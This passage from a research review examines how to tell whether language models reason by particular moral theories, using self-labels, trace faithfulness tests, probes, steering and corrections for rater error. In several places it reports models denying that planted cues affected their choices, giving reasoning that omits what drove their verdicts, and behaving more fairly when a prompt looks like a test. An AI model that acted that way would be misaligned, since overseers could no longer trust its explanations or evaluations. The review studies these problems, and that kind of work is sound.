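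A real change of label wouldn't prove that either label was false, since a model could reach the same verdict through different reasoning when it thinks for longer. The average amount of thinking also ranged from 33 tokens (words or parts of words) for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5, and Gemini's "off" setting still allowed a little thinking.

### Comparing self-labels with the words in the trace

The figure of 0.24 for Claude is weak evidence that its self-labels are wrong, because it comes from only 25 traces, of which 6 matched. Claude's other 261 traces contained no keyword. Madur explains that Claude tends to paraphrase moral ideas, for example by writing about respecting a person's autonomy, without using the standard philosophical terms. Claude's traces are also very short, so a single word such as "character" or "relationship" could often decide the keyword label.

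The companies also expose different material. Anthropic returned short, summary-like text, OpenAI returned summaries, and Together AI, which hosted DeepSeek and Qwen3.5, returned full traces. A summary can leave out the words that the keyword count needs. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of healthcare decisions, had a similar problem. It captured traces from two DeepSeek models and Claude Haiku, but OpenAI's API does not expose raw traces, so for the GPT models it used explanations they wrote before answering. Some of the DeepSeek traces mention what people deserved and then reject it as a reason. An explanation written for a reader could easily omit a rejected reason, so differences between companies in such a study may come from the kind of text collected.

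The high matches also deserve some suspicion, even though they are well above chance. If DeepSeek's keyword labels had the same frequencies as its self-labels, about 45 percent would match at random. The request for a theory label comes before the model starts thinking, so the trace can include planning how to fill in the form. "Utilitarian" and "deontolog" are both on the keyword list, so a model that wrote "utilitarian" in its trace while choosing a label, then copied it into the form, would count as a match regardless of what determined its verdict. Madur published the count for every keyword, so anyone could recalculate the matches without the theory names.

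Madur advises against relying on self-labels without checking them against the content of the reasoning. That check would catch some careless labels, but the same model wrote both the label and the reasoning, and both could be wrong about how it produced the answer.

### Replacing the trace

A trace is faithful if it shows the considerations that determined the answer. Kasat and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which models' explanations systematically misrepresented what drove their predictions. They worry about "moral ventriloquism", in which a model produces fluent moral arguments that have no causal connection to its choices. Zhu and Lazar are more positive about models' moral analysis, but they also say their results don't settle whether models make judgments for the right sort of reasons.

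One way to test faithfulness is to change the trace and see whether the answer changes. *MoReBench* (2025), which introduced the philosophers' dataset, did this for 30 cases. The researchers recorded each model's choice after its own trace, then replaced the trace with one written by a human expert. Some of the experts' traces supported the model's original choice and others opposed it. The supporting traces serve as a baseline, because a change of author and style alone might alter some choices. The paper concludes that traces are "moderately faithful" on moral questions.

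With 30 cases, the margin of error on any percentage can reach 18 points. The test also shows only that the content of a trace can influence the answer. A model that accepts any competent argument it is given would pass, even if its own traces regularly left out what influenced its answers.

A version designed for theory labels would keep the verdict fixed and change the theory. Researchers could give a model either a utilitarian or a deontological argument for telling Nadia's brother the truth, then ask it about a lie that would make everyone happier. If its answer about the lie depended on which argument it was given, the theory in the trace would have some effect on the model's later judgments. If the answer stayed the same, a label based on the trace would be of little use for predicting what the model would do next.

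### Adding a reason that the trace may not mention

Other researchers leave the trace unchanged and add something to the prompt that shouldn't decide a moral question. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) used nudges such as appeals to authority or majority opinion. On moral questions, the models followed harmful nudges 37.1 percent of the time and beneficial ones 36.8 percent of the time. These results are hard to reconcile with a stable moral theory deciding these cases.

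The researchers then classified 500 traces in which a model had given in to a misleading nudge. In 81.6 percent of the moral cases, the nudge had affected the reasoning, and the trace never reached the right conclusion. In another 16 percent, the reasoning supported a different answer from the one the model gave, so a theory label based on one of those traces would not describe an argument for the model's verdict.

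The larger group is harder for a rater because the argument and the verdict fit together. Suppose a model follows an expert's opinion and supports it with an argument about minimizing harm. "Utilitarian" describes the argument correctly, but without the expert's opinion the model might have reached the opposite verdict and defended it with an argument about rights. These percentages don't show how often traces mislead in general, since the sample contains only cases in which the nudge worked.

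*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* also asked models, after they had chosen, about cues added to their prompts. In its main task, a model chose which of two groups to save, such as five young people or six old ones. The researchers added a short cue favouring one group, for example that people in a recent survey had preferred to save it. Cues changed choices by an average of 15 percentage points, compared with about 1 point when the researchers repeated the original prompt. Some cues backfired, moving choices away from the group they favoured. In 78 percent of the trials in which a cue had significantly backfired, the model identified the cue but denied that it had affected the choice.

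The paper treats this as an inconsistency between what models say and what they do. But the effect is a change in how often a model makes a choice, while each denial is about a single choice. Suppose a cue meant to favour the old raises the share of answers that save the young from 50 to 65 percent. If the cue never switches an answer from the young to the old, 50 of every 65 answers for the young would have been the same without it. A model that always denied being affected would be correct for about 77 percent of those answers. The denials may still be uninformed, but the 78 percent figure doesn't show that most of them are false.

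Very large effects would make a better test. In one extreme case, a sentence about what a "helpful and thoughtful AI assistant" would do moved DeepSeek's choices from 47 to 95 percent. That sentence must have caused at least half of the resulting choices, so if DeepSeek denied its influence nearly every time, many of the denials would be false.

Models also differ in what they admit. In a small set of DeepSeek's backfires, the model said 92 percent of the time that the cue had affected its choice. Traces can be revealing as well. After seeing examples that favoured right-handed people, Grok noted the pattern and then looked for a hypothesis on which right-handed people would be more valuable. A judge that saw only the resulting argument might call it consequentialist. The full trace shows that the pattern came first and the argument second. (The order of reasons and decisions matters in the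 MoralLens results too, where explanations written after a decision were more consequentialist.)

### Decisions that change with the presentation

*Moral Safety in LLMs* is only indirectly relevant, because it recorded decisions without asking for reasons. It used 100 everyday dilemmas and either stated the race and gender of the people involved or made the model work them out from a logic puzzle. With the hardest puzzles, models became 4.4 percentage points more likely to switch to the option worse for the person described, but only 0.9 points more likely to switch in the person's favour. The paper calls this "performative compliance", meaning that models behave fairly when an explicit label makes the prompt look like a test of fairness.

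The finding matters for theory labels because no familiar moral theory gives weight to whether a person's race is stated or inferred. If a model's decision changes with the presentation, something other than the theory has affected it. But the puzzle also requires extra reasoning, which could itself change the decision. In a control that separated the two effects, the absence of a stated race explained the shift in frontier models, while the extra reasoning explained most of it in smaller ones. The average also obscures differences between models, as GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-235B shifted in the person's favour.

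Researchers could adapt the design by asking for a rationale in both versions. If a model gave the same deontological argument with the label and with the puzzle but decided differently, the argument could not explain the difference. If the argument changed too, researchers would still need to find out whether the new argument caused the new decision or was fitted to it afterwards.

### How a linear probe works

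Activations offer evidence that doesn't depend on what a model writes about itself. Each layer of a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers, its activations. In Llama 3.3 70B, each list has 8,192 numbers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes one of these lists, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

probability = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)

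Here the *h*s are the activations, and the probe learns the weights *w* and the constant *b* from labelled examples. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Training the probe doesn't change the language model. If the probe classifies new examples well, the activations contain information that separates the classes. But the model may not use that information, and the probe may have learned something that only correlates with the classes, such as the wording of the questions.

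Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, trained probes on six models using the five parts of ETHICS to test whether models represent the theories separately or reduce them all to a single scale from good to bad. Each probe learned to predict the correct answers in one part, so the "deontology" probe learned to recognize reasonable excuses, not deontological reasoning.

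In Llama 3.3 70B, probe accuracy reached about 95 percent for virtue ethics and 84 percent for utilitarianism. Xu and colleagues then tested each probe on the other parts. The deontology probe was right on 67 percent of the virtue items, but the commonsense probe was right on only 51 percent of the justice items, about chance. They argue that the models must represent the theories partly separately, because a single scale from good to bad would have produced uniform transfer.

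The format of the questions could also produce uneven transfer. The commonsense prompts ask whether something is morally acceptable, while the virtue prompts ask whether behaviour reflects a trait. Cruel behaviour reflects the trait of cruelty, so the correct answer to a virtue prompt can be yes even though the behaviour is bad. A model with only one moral scale would still fail to transfer between these questions.

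The 67 percent should also be compared with a baseline. The trait did not apply in about 88 percent of the virtue items that Huang and colleagues sampled from the same dataset. If Xu and colleagues' test items had a similar share of "no" answers, always answering no would have scored higher than the transferred probe, and the virtue probe's 95 percent would be less impressive.

### Three checks that the probes failed

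Xu and colleagues also looked for cases in which the deontology and utilitarianism probes disagreed. They scored the conflict as follows:

conflict = |p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u)

Each *p* is one probe's probability, and the matching confidence *c* is twice the distance of *p* from 0.5. If the deontology probe gives 0.9 and the utilitarianism probe gives 0.1, both confidences are 0.8 and the conflict is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the utilitarianism probe gives 0.5, its confidence is zero, so the conflict is also zero.

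In the three models tested, answers varied more when the conflict score was high, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.36. This may not show an effect of conflict between theories, because one probe learned to recognize reasonable excuses and the other learned which of two events is preferable. Opposite predictions from the two probes therefore need not mean that duty and welfare favour different acts.

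After submitting the paper, Xu and colleagues ran further checks and reported that the probes had done badly:

- **Paraphrase.** When they reworded the scenarios without changing the meaning, the probes' new predictions had only a low correlation with the old ones. The probes had partly learned the wording of the dataset.
- **Steering.** They added the direction a probe had learned to the model's activations while it was answering. This changed whether the model preferred option A or B but didn't make its ethical answers more accurate.
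- **Difficulty.** Harder scenarios might cause both more disagreement between the probes and more variable answers. Xu and colleagues had not controlled for this, and their preliminary analysis suggested that it was a real concern.

The steering result suggests that the probes had partly learned the answer letters, since every prompt ended with a choice between A and B. But greater accuracy isn't quite the right test of a theory, because steering a model towards deontology should make duties count for more, which could raise or lower its score on a particular set of questions. Pairs of cases that differ only in whether an act breaks a promise would test more directly whether steering has this effect.

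Xu and colleagues maintain that the pattern of transfer is still a sound description of the models. It does accurately describe how the probes performed, but if the probes depend on wording, the pattern may show which parts of ETHICS are worded similarly rather than how a model organizes moral theories.

### Probes that learn a judge's labels

Huang and colleagues started from the models' own reasoning. Their probes took the activations at the end of each reasoning step and predicted how their judge, GPT-OSS-120B, had divided its 100 points. They measured the error with Kullback–Leibler divergence:

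divergence = Σ yₖ log(yₖ / ŷₖ)

Here *yₖ* is the judge's share for theory *k* and *ŷₖ* is the probe's prediction. The divergence is zero if they match exactly.

| Prediction | Error for Llama 3.3 70B | Error for Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for all five theories | 0.199 | 0.189 |
| The average shares for that step | 0.159 | 0.165 |
| Best probe | 0.123 | 0.137 |

The probes clearly beat a guess based only on the step number, but for Llama, the step number alone accounts for about half of their improvement over a guess that gives every theory an equal share. The probes named the judge's top theory 43 percent of the time at the first step. By the last step, this had risen to 63 percent for Llama and 67 percent for Qwen.

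These probes inherit the judge's errors. If the judge overrates utilitarianism whenever a text discusses several people's interests, a probe that accurately predicts the judge's scores will do the same. A low prediction error is therefore no evidence that the labels are right.

The activations also come from the end of each step, after the model has written the text that the judge scored, so they very likely contain information about that text. To test whether they contain anything more, researchers could train a second classifier on the words alone. If it predicted the judge's scores equally well, the probe would add nothing to what a reader can already see. Researchers could also try to predict the theory from activations recorded before the model starts to write. Success would be better evidence that the theory influences the text, although the scenario alone may make some theories more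 likely.

A probe trained on one model and tested on the other had an error of 0.182, worse than guessing from the step number. Huang and colleagues conclude that the representations are mostly specific to each model. But the 500th number in Llama's activations has no particular connection to the 500th in Qwen's, so the probe would probably fail even if both models represented the theories in equivalent ways.

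Their steering experiment doesn't establish a causal role either. Before steering, both models were slightly more accurate on responses that kept to one theory than on responses that drifted between theories. Steering widened this gap from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points in Qwen, but in Llama the gap fell from 1.3 points to −0.2. The steered models also ran at lower numerical precision than the unsteered ones, which could account for some of the change. The experiment measured accuracy, so even the same effect in both models wouldn't have shown that a utilitarian direction produces utilitarian verdicts.

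Telling a model which theory to use is a simpler intervention. In another of Huang and colleagues' experiments, models that reasoned in steps were right 60.8 percent of the time when they could choose their theories and 53.4 percent when the prompt prescribed one, so at least some verdicts must have changed. When models answered in free form, prescribing a theory made almost no difference to accuracy (54.0 against 53.8 percent), though changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out. A more useful analysis would check whether models told to be utilitarian reached the verdicts that utilitarianism supports.

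### Using labels for justifications

A theory label can still describe the justification a model gives its reader. A justification may influence readers whether or not it explains the verdict. The people who discussed dilemmas with a deontological or utilitarian chatbot, for example, gave different answers two weeks later. A school choosing a chatbot for ethics lessons could reasonably want to know whether nearly all of the chatbot's arguments are about outcomes. To find out, it needs reliable labels for the text but doesn't need to know what happened inside the model.

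Labels can also help researchers find justifications that a model doesn't stick to. For example, DeepSeek's rule about theft conflicts with the verdict about the hungry children. Researchers could collect answers that cite an exceptionless duty, give the same model cases in which following the duty would have bad consequences, and report how often it abandons the duty. A high rate would show that the stated rule is a poor guide to the model's verdicts, even if nobody knew what had produced them.

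It is worth testing whether labels predict a model's verdicts, separately from whether they describe how it reached them. Researchers could label the model's rationales on one set of cases, use the labels to predict its verdicts on another, and check whether those predictions are more accurate than predictions from the earlier verdicts alone. If they are, the labels would be useful in practice, but this wouldn't prove that the model had applied the theory.

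Without such evidence, "GPT-5.5 justified its verdict in utilitarian terms" is a safer claim than "GPT-5.5 reasoned as a utilitarian". The difference matters most when someone uses the label to predict what a model will do. A hospital that wants a model never to sacrifice one patient to save several others should test the model's decisions on many such cases, varying the wording and raising the number of patients to be saved, rather than choose a model because its explanations sound deontological.

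## Coding considerations and correcting for label error

To label a model's justification utilitarian, a rater has to identify the reasons in the text and then decide which theory they belong to. Two raters can agree on the reasons and still choose different theories. Researchers can therefore ask raters only which considerations a response relies on, such as lives saved, a broken promise, the character an act would show, or someone's dependence on the agent, and then infer the theory in a separate step.

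### One answer coded twice

Suppose a river is flooding and Marta has the only boat on her street. She has promised to spend the night with her father, who can't get out of bed without help. A model advises: "Marta should take the boat. Four people could drown if she stays. She would be breaking a promise, and her father needs her, so she should ask someone to sit with him. No decent neighbour would stay at home tonight."

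Two invented raters code this answer both ways.

| | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Theory label | Utilitarian | Virtue ethics |
| Lives saved | Supports the verdict | Supports the verdict |
| Promise broken | Counts against it | Counts against it |
| Dependence on another | Counts against it | Counts against it |
| Character shown | Absent | Supports the verdict |

The text doesn't reveal whether the four lives or the remark about decency is more basic, and the raters no longer have to agree on that. They still disagree about whether "no decent neighbour" is a reason about character or just an emphatic way of saying that Marta should go. A codebook rule could settle this, for example that raters count character only when the text names a trait.

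The coding also casts doubt on rater A's label. A strict utilitarian gives a broken promise no weight apart from its effects, but A recorded the promise as counting against the verdict. A follower of Ross could have written the whole answer. If the researchers publish the codes and the rule for turning them into theories, a reader who dislikes the rule can apply another one without recoding anything. (MoralLens has this advantage, which is why its treatment of coin tosses would be easy to fix.)

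Agreement can still be low when coding considerations, as the low overlap on Machidon and colleagues' ten principles showed. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash listed the values in models' judgments. When it repeated the task, about four values in five stayed the same. A human check and two other model judges agreed with it on three to four values in five. If every list has five values, sharing three to four of them gives a Jaccard overlap of 0.43 to 0.67.

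Researchers must also choose whether to count considerations or compare their shares. Zhu and Lazar used GPT-5.4 mini to sort the points that appeared only in a philosopher's list or only in a model's list.

| Kind of point | Only in a philosopher's list | Only in a model's list |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences, harm or benefit | 917 (36%) | 878 (15%) |
| Duties, rights or autonomy | 237 (9%) | 397 (7%) |
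| Practical wisdom or framing | 542 (21%) | 2,559 (45%) |
| All points, including other kinds | 2,542 | 5,748 |

The models added more points about duties than the philosophers did, but those points made up a smaller share of what they added, because so many of their other points were about framing the problem or connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. From the same table, one could defensibly describe the models as either more or less deontological than the philosophers, depending on whether one compares counts or shares.

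### Criteria written for one case at a time

*MoReBench*, by Chiu and colleagues, has a separate list of considerations for each of its 1,000 dilemmas. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote the lists, which contain 23,018 criteria in total and at least 20 per dilemma. A second expert reviewed each list. A model judge then marks each criterion yes or no for a given response.

In one dilemma, a climbing team on a medical research expedition must decide whether to continue to the summit when Alex, its strongest climber, shows signs of altitude sickness. One criterion is that the response considers the burden on the team if Alex gets worse. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3, and negative weights mark things a response should avoid, such as recommending that the team leave Alex behind. About 39 percent of all criteria concern identifying considerations, and 24 percent concern explaining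 how they interact. The rest cover clear reasoning, helpful conclusions and avoiding harmful advice.

Under the instructions, criteria should be as neutral between theories as possible, but the Alex list isn't entirely neutral. A response earns 3 points for weighing at least two competing values and loses 3 for claiming that one option is universally correct. A follower of Ross would do well on both criteria, while someone who thinks the duty to Alex settles the matter could lose points for saying so plainly.

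To validate the judge, two experts independently graded three models' responses to 100 dilemmas, with a kappa of 0.75 between them. The researchers then picked one expert's grades at random as the correct answers for 7,176 pairs of a response and a criterion. They measured the judge by macro-F1, which averages its scores on "yes" and "no" answers so that the more common answer doesn't dominate. GPT-OSS-120B scored 76.3 on the group of responses where it did worst. GPT-5 scored 77.5 but cost about 80 times as much, so the researchers chose GPT-OSS-120B.

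These two figures look similar but are on different scales. If the judge and the expert assign "yes" equally often, kappa is twice macro-F1 minus one, so 0.763 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.53. The judge's overall figure should be somewhat better, because 0.763 is the score for its worst group, but agreement between the judge and an expert was probably still noticeably lower than agreement between two experts.

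The wording of a criterion also affects whether a response meets it. Zhu and Lazar found 5,181 pairs of criteria, one written by a philosopher and one by a model, that made the same or nearly the same point. The judge marked responses as meeting the model's version 89.4 percent of the time and the philosopher's version 81.4 percent of the time. Philosophers often added conditions, such as requiring a solution to be both suitable and humane. Coding considerations therefore also requires a careful codebook, with one consideration per question.

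*MoReBench* tests named theories in a separate set of 150 scenarios, which covers the five theories that Huang and colleagues also used. Each prompt names and defines one theory, and experts wrote the criteria from that theory's point of view. Models averaged 65.9 percent for Kantian deontology and 64.8 percent for Bentham's utilitarianism, but 58.0 percent for virtue ethics and 56.7 percent for Gauthier's contractarianism.

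The paper describes this as partiality towards the first two theories. However, each theory had its own scenarios and criteria, so the criteria for contractarianism may have been harder to meet. The highest and lowest averages differ by 9 points, half the average increase that Zhu and Lazar got by rewording the main set's criteria. Also, a model that is good at following instructions to be utilitarian does not necessarily prefer utilitarianism without those instructions.

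### Keeping only what respondents confirm

Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas*, avoid free text. Their questionnaire, VirtueMap, has seven everyday dilemmas with five possible responses each. In one, a colleague has made a mistake in a spreadsheet, and the responses range from reporting it immediately to leaving it alone. A model ranks the responses from most to least ethical. Its score for each of five virtues, such as courage or truthfulness, depends on how closely this ranking matches a reference ordering for that virtue.

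The researchers proposed the reference orderings. More than 100 people then saw each ordering with a definition of the virtue and confirmed or corrected the ordering. The researchers kept only the orderings that at least 95 percent of these people confirmed.

This rule makes agreement look high for two reasons. The first is anchoring, since respondents saw the proposed answer. Five responses can go in 120 orders, so 95 percent of people would be very unlikely to produce the same one independently. Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos acknowledge this risk and suggest a comparison with people who rank the responses without seeing a proposed answer.

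The second reason is selection. Suppose 92 percent of the public would confirm a certain ordering. With 101 respondents, it has about a 17 percent chance of reaching the 95 percent threshold. If researchers start with many such orderings and keep only those that reach the threshold, every ordering they keep will show at least 95 percent agreement, but only about 92 percent of new respondents would confirm it. Researchers shouldn't quote the 95 percent as a measure of reliability, because they used it to select the orderings. They could measure reliability by showing the retained orderings to new people, and report how many of the proposed orderings missed the threshold.

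Questionnaire designers can reasonably discard hard items because they choose the questions. But discarding reasoning traces on which raters disagree changes what is being studied. *MoReBench*'s kappa of 0.75 is lower than 95 percent but more informative, because it comes from randomly chosen dilemmas.

VirtueMap also reports that when a model ranked the same responses twice, it put 90.3 percent of the pairs in the same order on average, compared with 50 percent by chance. The researchers shuffled the options before prompting, which makes this a harder test than repeating them in the same order. But a consistent profile doesn't identify a theory. A utilitarian could rank immediate disclosure of the spreadsheet mistake first because other people might rely on the wrong numbers, and would get credit for whichever virtues the key associates with disclosure.

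### Recovering a theory from instructed answers

Researchers can also test theory labels by telling a model which theory to use, hiding that instruction from raters, and checking whether the raters can identify the theory. Huang and colleagues' model judge gave the assigned theory the highest score in 94 to 100 percent of responses.

Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026), in *Where Paths Split*, came close to running this test with people. They edited the activations of three older open models to push their answers towards utilitarianism or deontology. They mainly measured how likely the model was to name utilitarianism rather than deontology at the start of its answer, and also counted which theory each answer named. Crowd workers then read 100 answers from each of two models. Each answer began by naming a theory, and the workers decided whether the justification that followed matched it. They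 judged that the two matched in 81 percent of Llama 2's answers and 85 percent of Vicuna's.

Every answer named a theory, so the workers weren't blind to which one they should look for. A worker who said yes to everything would also have produced a rate of 100 percent, so the 81 and 85 percent are not quite accuracy rates. Swapping the two theory names in half of the answers would have shown whether the workers could spot a mismatch. The results still suggest that relying on theory names is risky, because even these workers thought the justification didn't fit the name in 15 to 19 percent of cases.

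*Why Are We Moral?* (2025) is closer to a test based on behaviour. In its simulation, researchers gave each agent a moral type, and a model judge tried to infer the type from the agent's actions. The judge was usually right but sometimes confused agents who return favours with agents who put their family first, because both help others in similar ways. These types aren't moral theories, but utilitarians and deontologists can be just as hard to tell apart by their actions.

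Good results on instructed answers may not carry over to spontaneous ones. Xu and colleagues left theory names out of their prompts because a model can respond to "utilitarian" with a stock phrase like "maximize welfare". A judge that only looks for such phrases will do well on instructed answers and badly on answers like the one about Marta. Every instructed answer also has an assigned theory, usually just one, while a spontaneous answer may draw on several theories or none.

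The assigned theory isn't always the correct label either. *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) used prompts that hinted at a theory without naming it. In one scenario, someone tells their dying mother, who has dementia, that her late husband is at the grocery store. A prompt designed to encourage deontology stressed the universal duty to tell the truth. Llama 3.1 8B replied that the lie could be "a morally justifiable act of compassion". A blind rater who labelled this reply "care ethics" might be marked wrong for a correct reading, because the assigned theory was deontology.

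A fair test would therefore mix instructed and uninstructed answers, remove the theory names, and offer "several" and "none" as labels. Other raters would first check whether the model had followed its instructions.

### Rewording the case or the answer

A label should also stay the same under changes that don't matter morally. Nokhiz and colleagues asked three small models about four scenarios, with three versions of the prompt for each theory. They translated the replies into formal logic and looked for contradictions between them. Replies to different versions conflicted in 25 percent of pairs for deontology and 22 percent for utilitarianism. For the dementia scenario with deontological prompts, the figure was 78 percent.

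These figures probably overstate the inconsistency. One version of the dementia prompt describes the lie as breaking a duty. Another describes telling the truth as putting a rigid rule above the duty to protect someone vulnerable. Both then ask "Is this morally correct?", so "this" refers to opposite acts. In the paper's worked example, the answer depends on motivations and consequences in one reply, and on weighing honesty against harm in the other. Most readers would consider these replies compatible. With three pairs for each model, theory and scenario, a single doubtful contradiction changes the rate by 33 percentage points.

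Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used a better comparison because they also measured how often a model changed its verdict when the input stayed the same. Verdicts changed on 4 to 13 percent of these repeated runs, so the 7.5 percent reversed by superficial rewording could be noise. Telling the story from another person's point of view reversed 24.3 percent, which is clearly more than noise.

Rewording had a much larger effect in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), which used a published scenario about insider trading by an AI system. The researchers ran each version 300 times per model and measured the effect on verdicts with Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association). Changing the manager's name or the stock produced values of 0.11 to 0.16, while changing the wording and sentence structure produced values above 0.53. The results may differ from those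 of the previous study because this one rewrote more of the text, or because a single scenario can be unusually sensitive.

Both studies tested verdicts, but a theory label can change while the verdict stays the same. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) proposes a test better suited to theory labels. Researchers would fix a coding rule in advance, then compare verdicts and substantive reasons across morally equivalent versions of a case. Substantive reasons are the considerations that affect the decision, however the model phrases them.

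As with verdicts, the researchers would need to know how often labels change without any rewording. Madur's models didn't always repeat their self-labels when given the same prompt again. Label changes after rewording would be evidence of a problem only if they were more frequent than changes on repetition. Rewording the *answer* instead of the case tests the rater, because the argument stays the same. Xu and colleagues' probes failed when the scenarios were reworded, which shows that a classifier can look accurate and still fail a rewording test.

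### Predicting verdicts on new cases

If a label describes a lasting tendency, it should help predict the model's verdicts in new cases where the theories disagree. Huang and colleagues ran a related experiment, but it predicts how easily a model can be persuaded, not which verdict it reaches.

Huang and colleagues also found in their pilot that scores for how sound the reasoning looked didn't predict accuracy. The correlations were −0.26 and −0.46 on two datasets. But with only six models, a correlation has to be above about 0.8 in absolute value to be statistically significant, so the pilot could easily have missed a real relationship.

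A prediction test also needs the right baseline. In a hypothetical example, researchers label a model's answers to 100 cases, then pair each case with a new one on which utilitarians and deontologists disagree.

| Label on the first case | Utilitarian verdict on the new case | Deontological verdict on the new case |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 45 | 15 |
| Deontological | 25 | 15 |

The label is related to the later verdict, since the model gave the utilitarian verdict in 75 percent of new cases after a utilitarian label and in 62.5 percent after a deontological one. But predicting each verdict from the label would be right in only 60 of the 100 cases (45 with a utilitarian label and 15 with a deontological one), while always predicting the utilitarian verdict would be right in 70. The researchers should report both results, because labels predict verdicts here only in a sense that is little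 use to anyone choosing a model.

### What label errors do to a comparison

Even a fairly accurate rater can distort a comparison between models. Call the share of truly utilitarian answers that the rater labels utilitarian the *sensitivity*, and the share of other answers that the rater correctly leaves out the *specificity*. The share of answers that end up with the label is

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

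Suppose both rates are 0.85, and 20 percent of one model's answers and 40 percent of another's are truly utilitarian. The observed shares are

- first model: 0.85 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.29
- second model: 0.85 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.43

The true difference of 20 points appears as 14. Labeling errors affect the first model most because it has more non-utilitarian answers to mislabel. Mislabeled answers account for 12 of its 29 points, so about two in five of its "utilitarian" labels are wrong.

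Solving the equation for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the first model this is (0.29 − 0.15) / 0.70 = 0.20, and for the second (0.43 − 0.15) / 0.70 = 0.40.

The correction increases both the gap and its margin of error. With 200 answers from each model, the observed gap is 14 points, give or take 9, and the corrected gap is 20 points, give or take 13. The real uncertainty is larger, because researchers also estimate the sensitivity and specificity, and small samples are as much a problem here as for kappa. If these two rates add up to 1, the denominator is zero and no correction is possible, because the rater is equally likely to apply the label whether or not it is correct. In this example, an observed share of 10 percent would give a corrected share of −7 percent, a sign that chance or the wrong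 error rates had affected the result.

### When error rates differ between models

A rater may also find some models harder to label than others. Suppose 30 percent of the answers from each of two models, A and B, are truly utilitarian, but B ends most answers with a list of likely effects, whatever the answer's main reason. The rater then wrongly labels more of B's answers than A's as utilitarian.

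| | Sensitivity | Specificity | True share | Observed share | Share corrected with 0.85 for both rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.85 | 0.85 | 30% | 36% | 30% |
| Model B | 0.90 | 0.70 | 30% | 48% | 47% |

The labels show a difference of 12 points where none exists. Correcting both models with A's error rates increases this false difference to 17 points. Collecting more answers would make the wrong figure more precise but wouldn't correct it.

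Differences in writing style can easily be this large. Madur's keyword list matched cues in every DeepSeek trace but in few of Claude's, so it would have missed most of Claude's utilitarian reasoning, however much there was.

Changing the judge can have an even bigger effect. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025) compared several models' labels with human ones on the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus. For authority, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a sensitivity of 0.755 and a specificity of 0.622, while GPT-4o mini had 0.237 and 0.904. The paper's figures imply that people applied the label to about 19 percent of the comments, while Claude would have applied it to about 45 percent and GPT-4o mini to about 12 percent. Correcting GPT-4o mini's share would mean dividing by 0.141, which would turn an error of 2 percentage points in the observed share into one of 14.

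Researchers who compare models should therefore estimate the judge's error rates separately for each model. They could draw a random sample of each model's ordinary answers, have several people label them without knowing which model wrote them, and compare the judge's labels with theirs. Instructed answers are a poor substitute for ordinary ones in this check. Huang and colleagues' judge labeled instructed answers almost perfectly, so error rates estimated from them would imply that its labels on ordinary answers need hardly any correction.

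The correction also depends on which labels the researchers treat as correct. Careful readers can usually settle whether an answer mentions the number of lives saved, so the error rate for that code has a clear meaning. For "utilitarian", researchers can only compare the judge's labels with those of a panel applying a particular codebook. The corrected figure therefore estimates how many answers that panel would have labelled utilitarian, and another panel with a different codebook might reach a different number.
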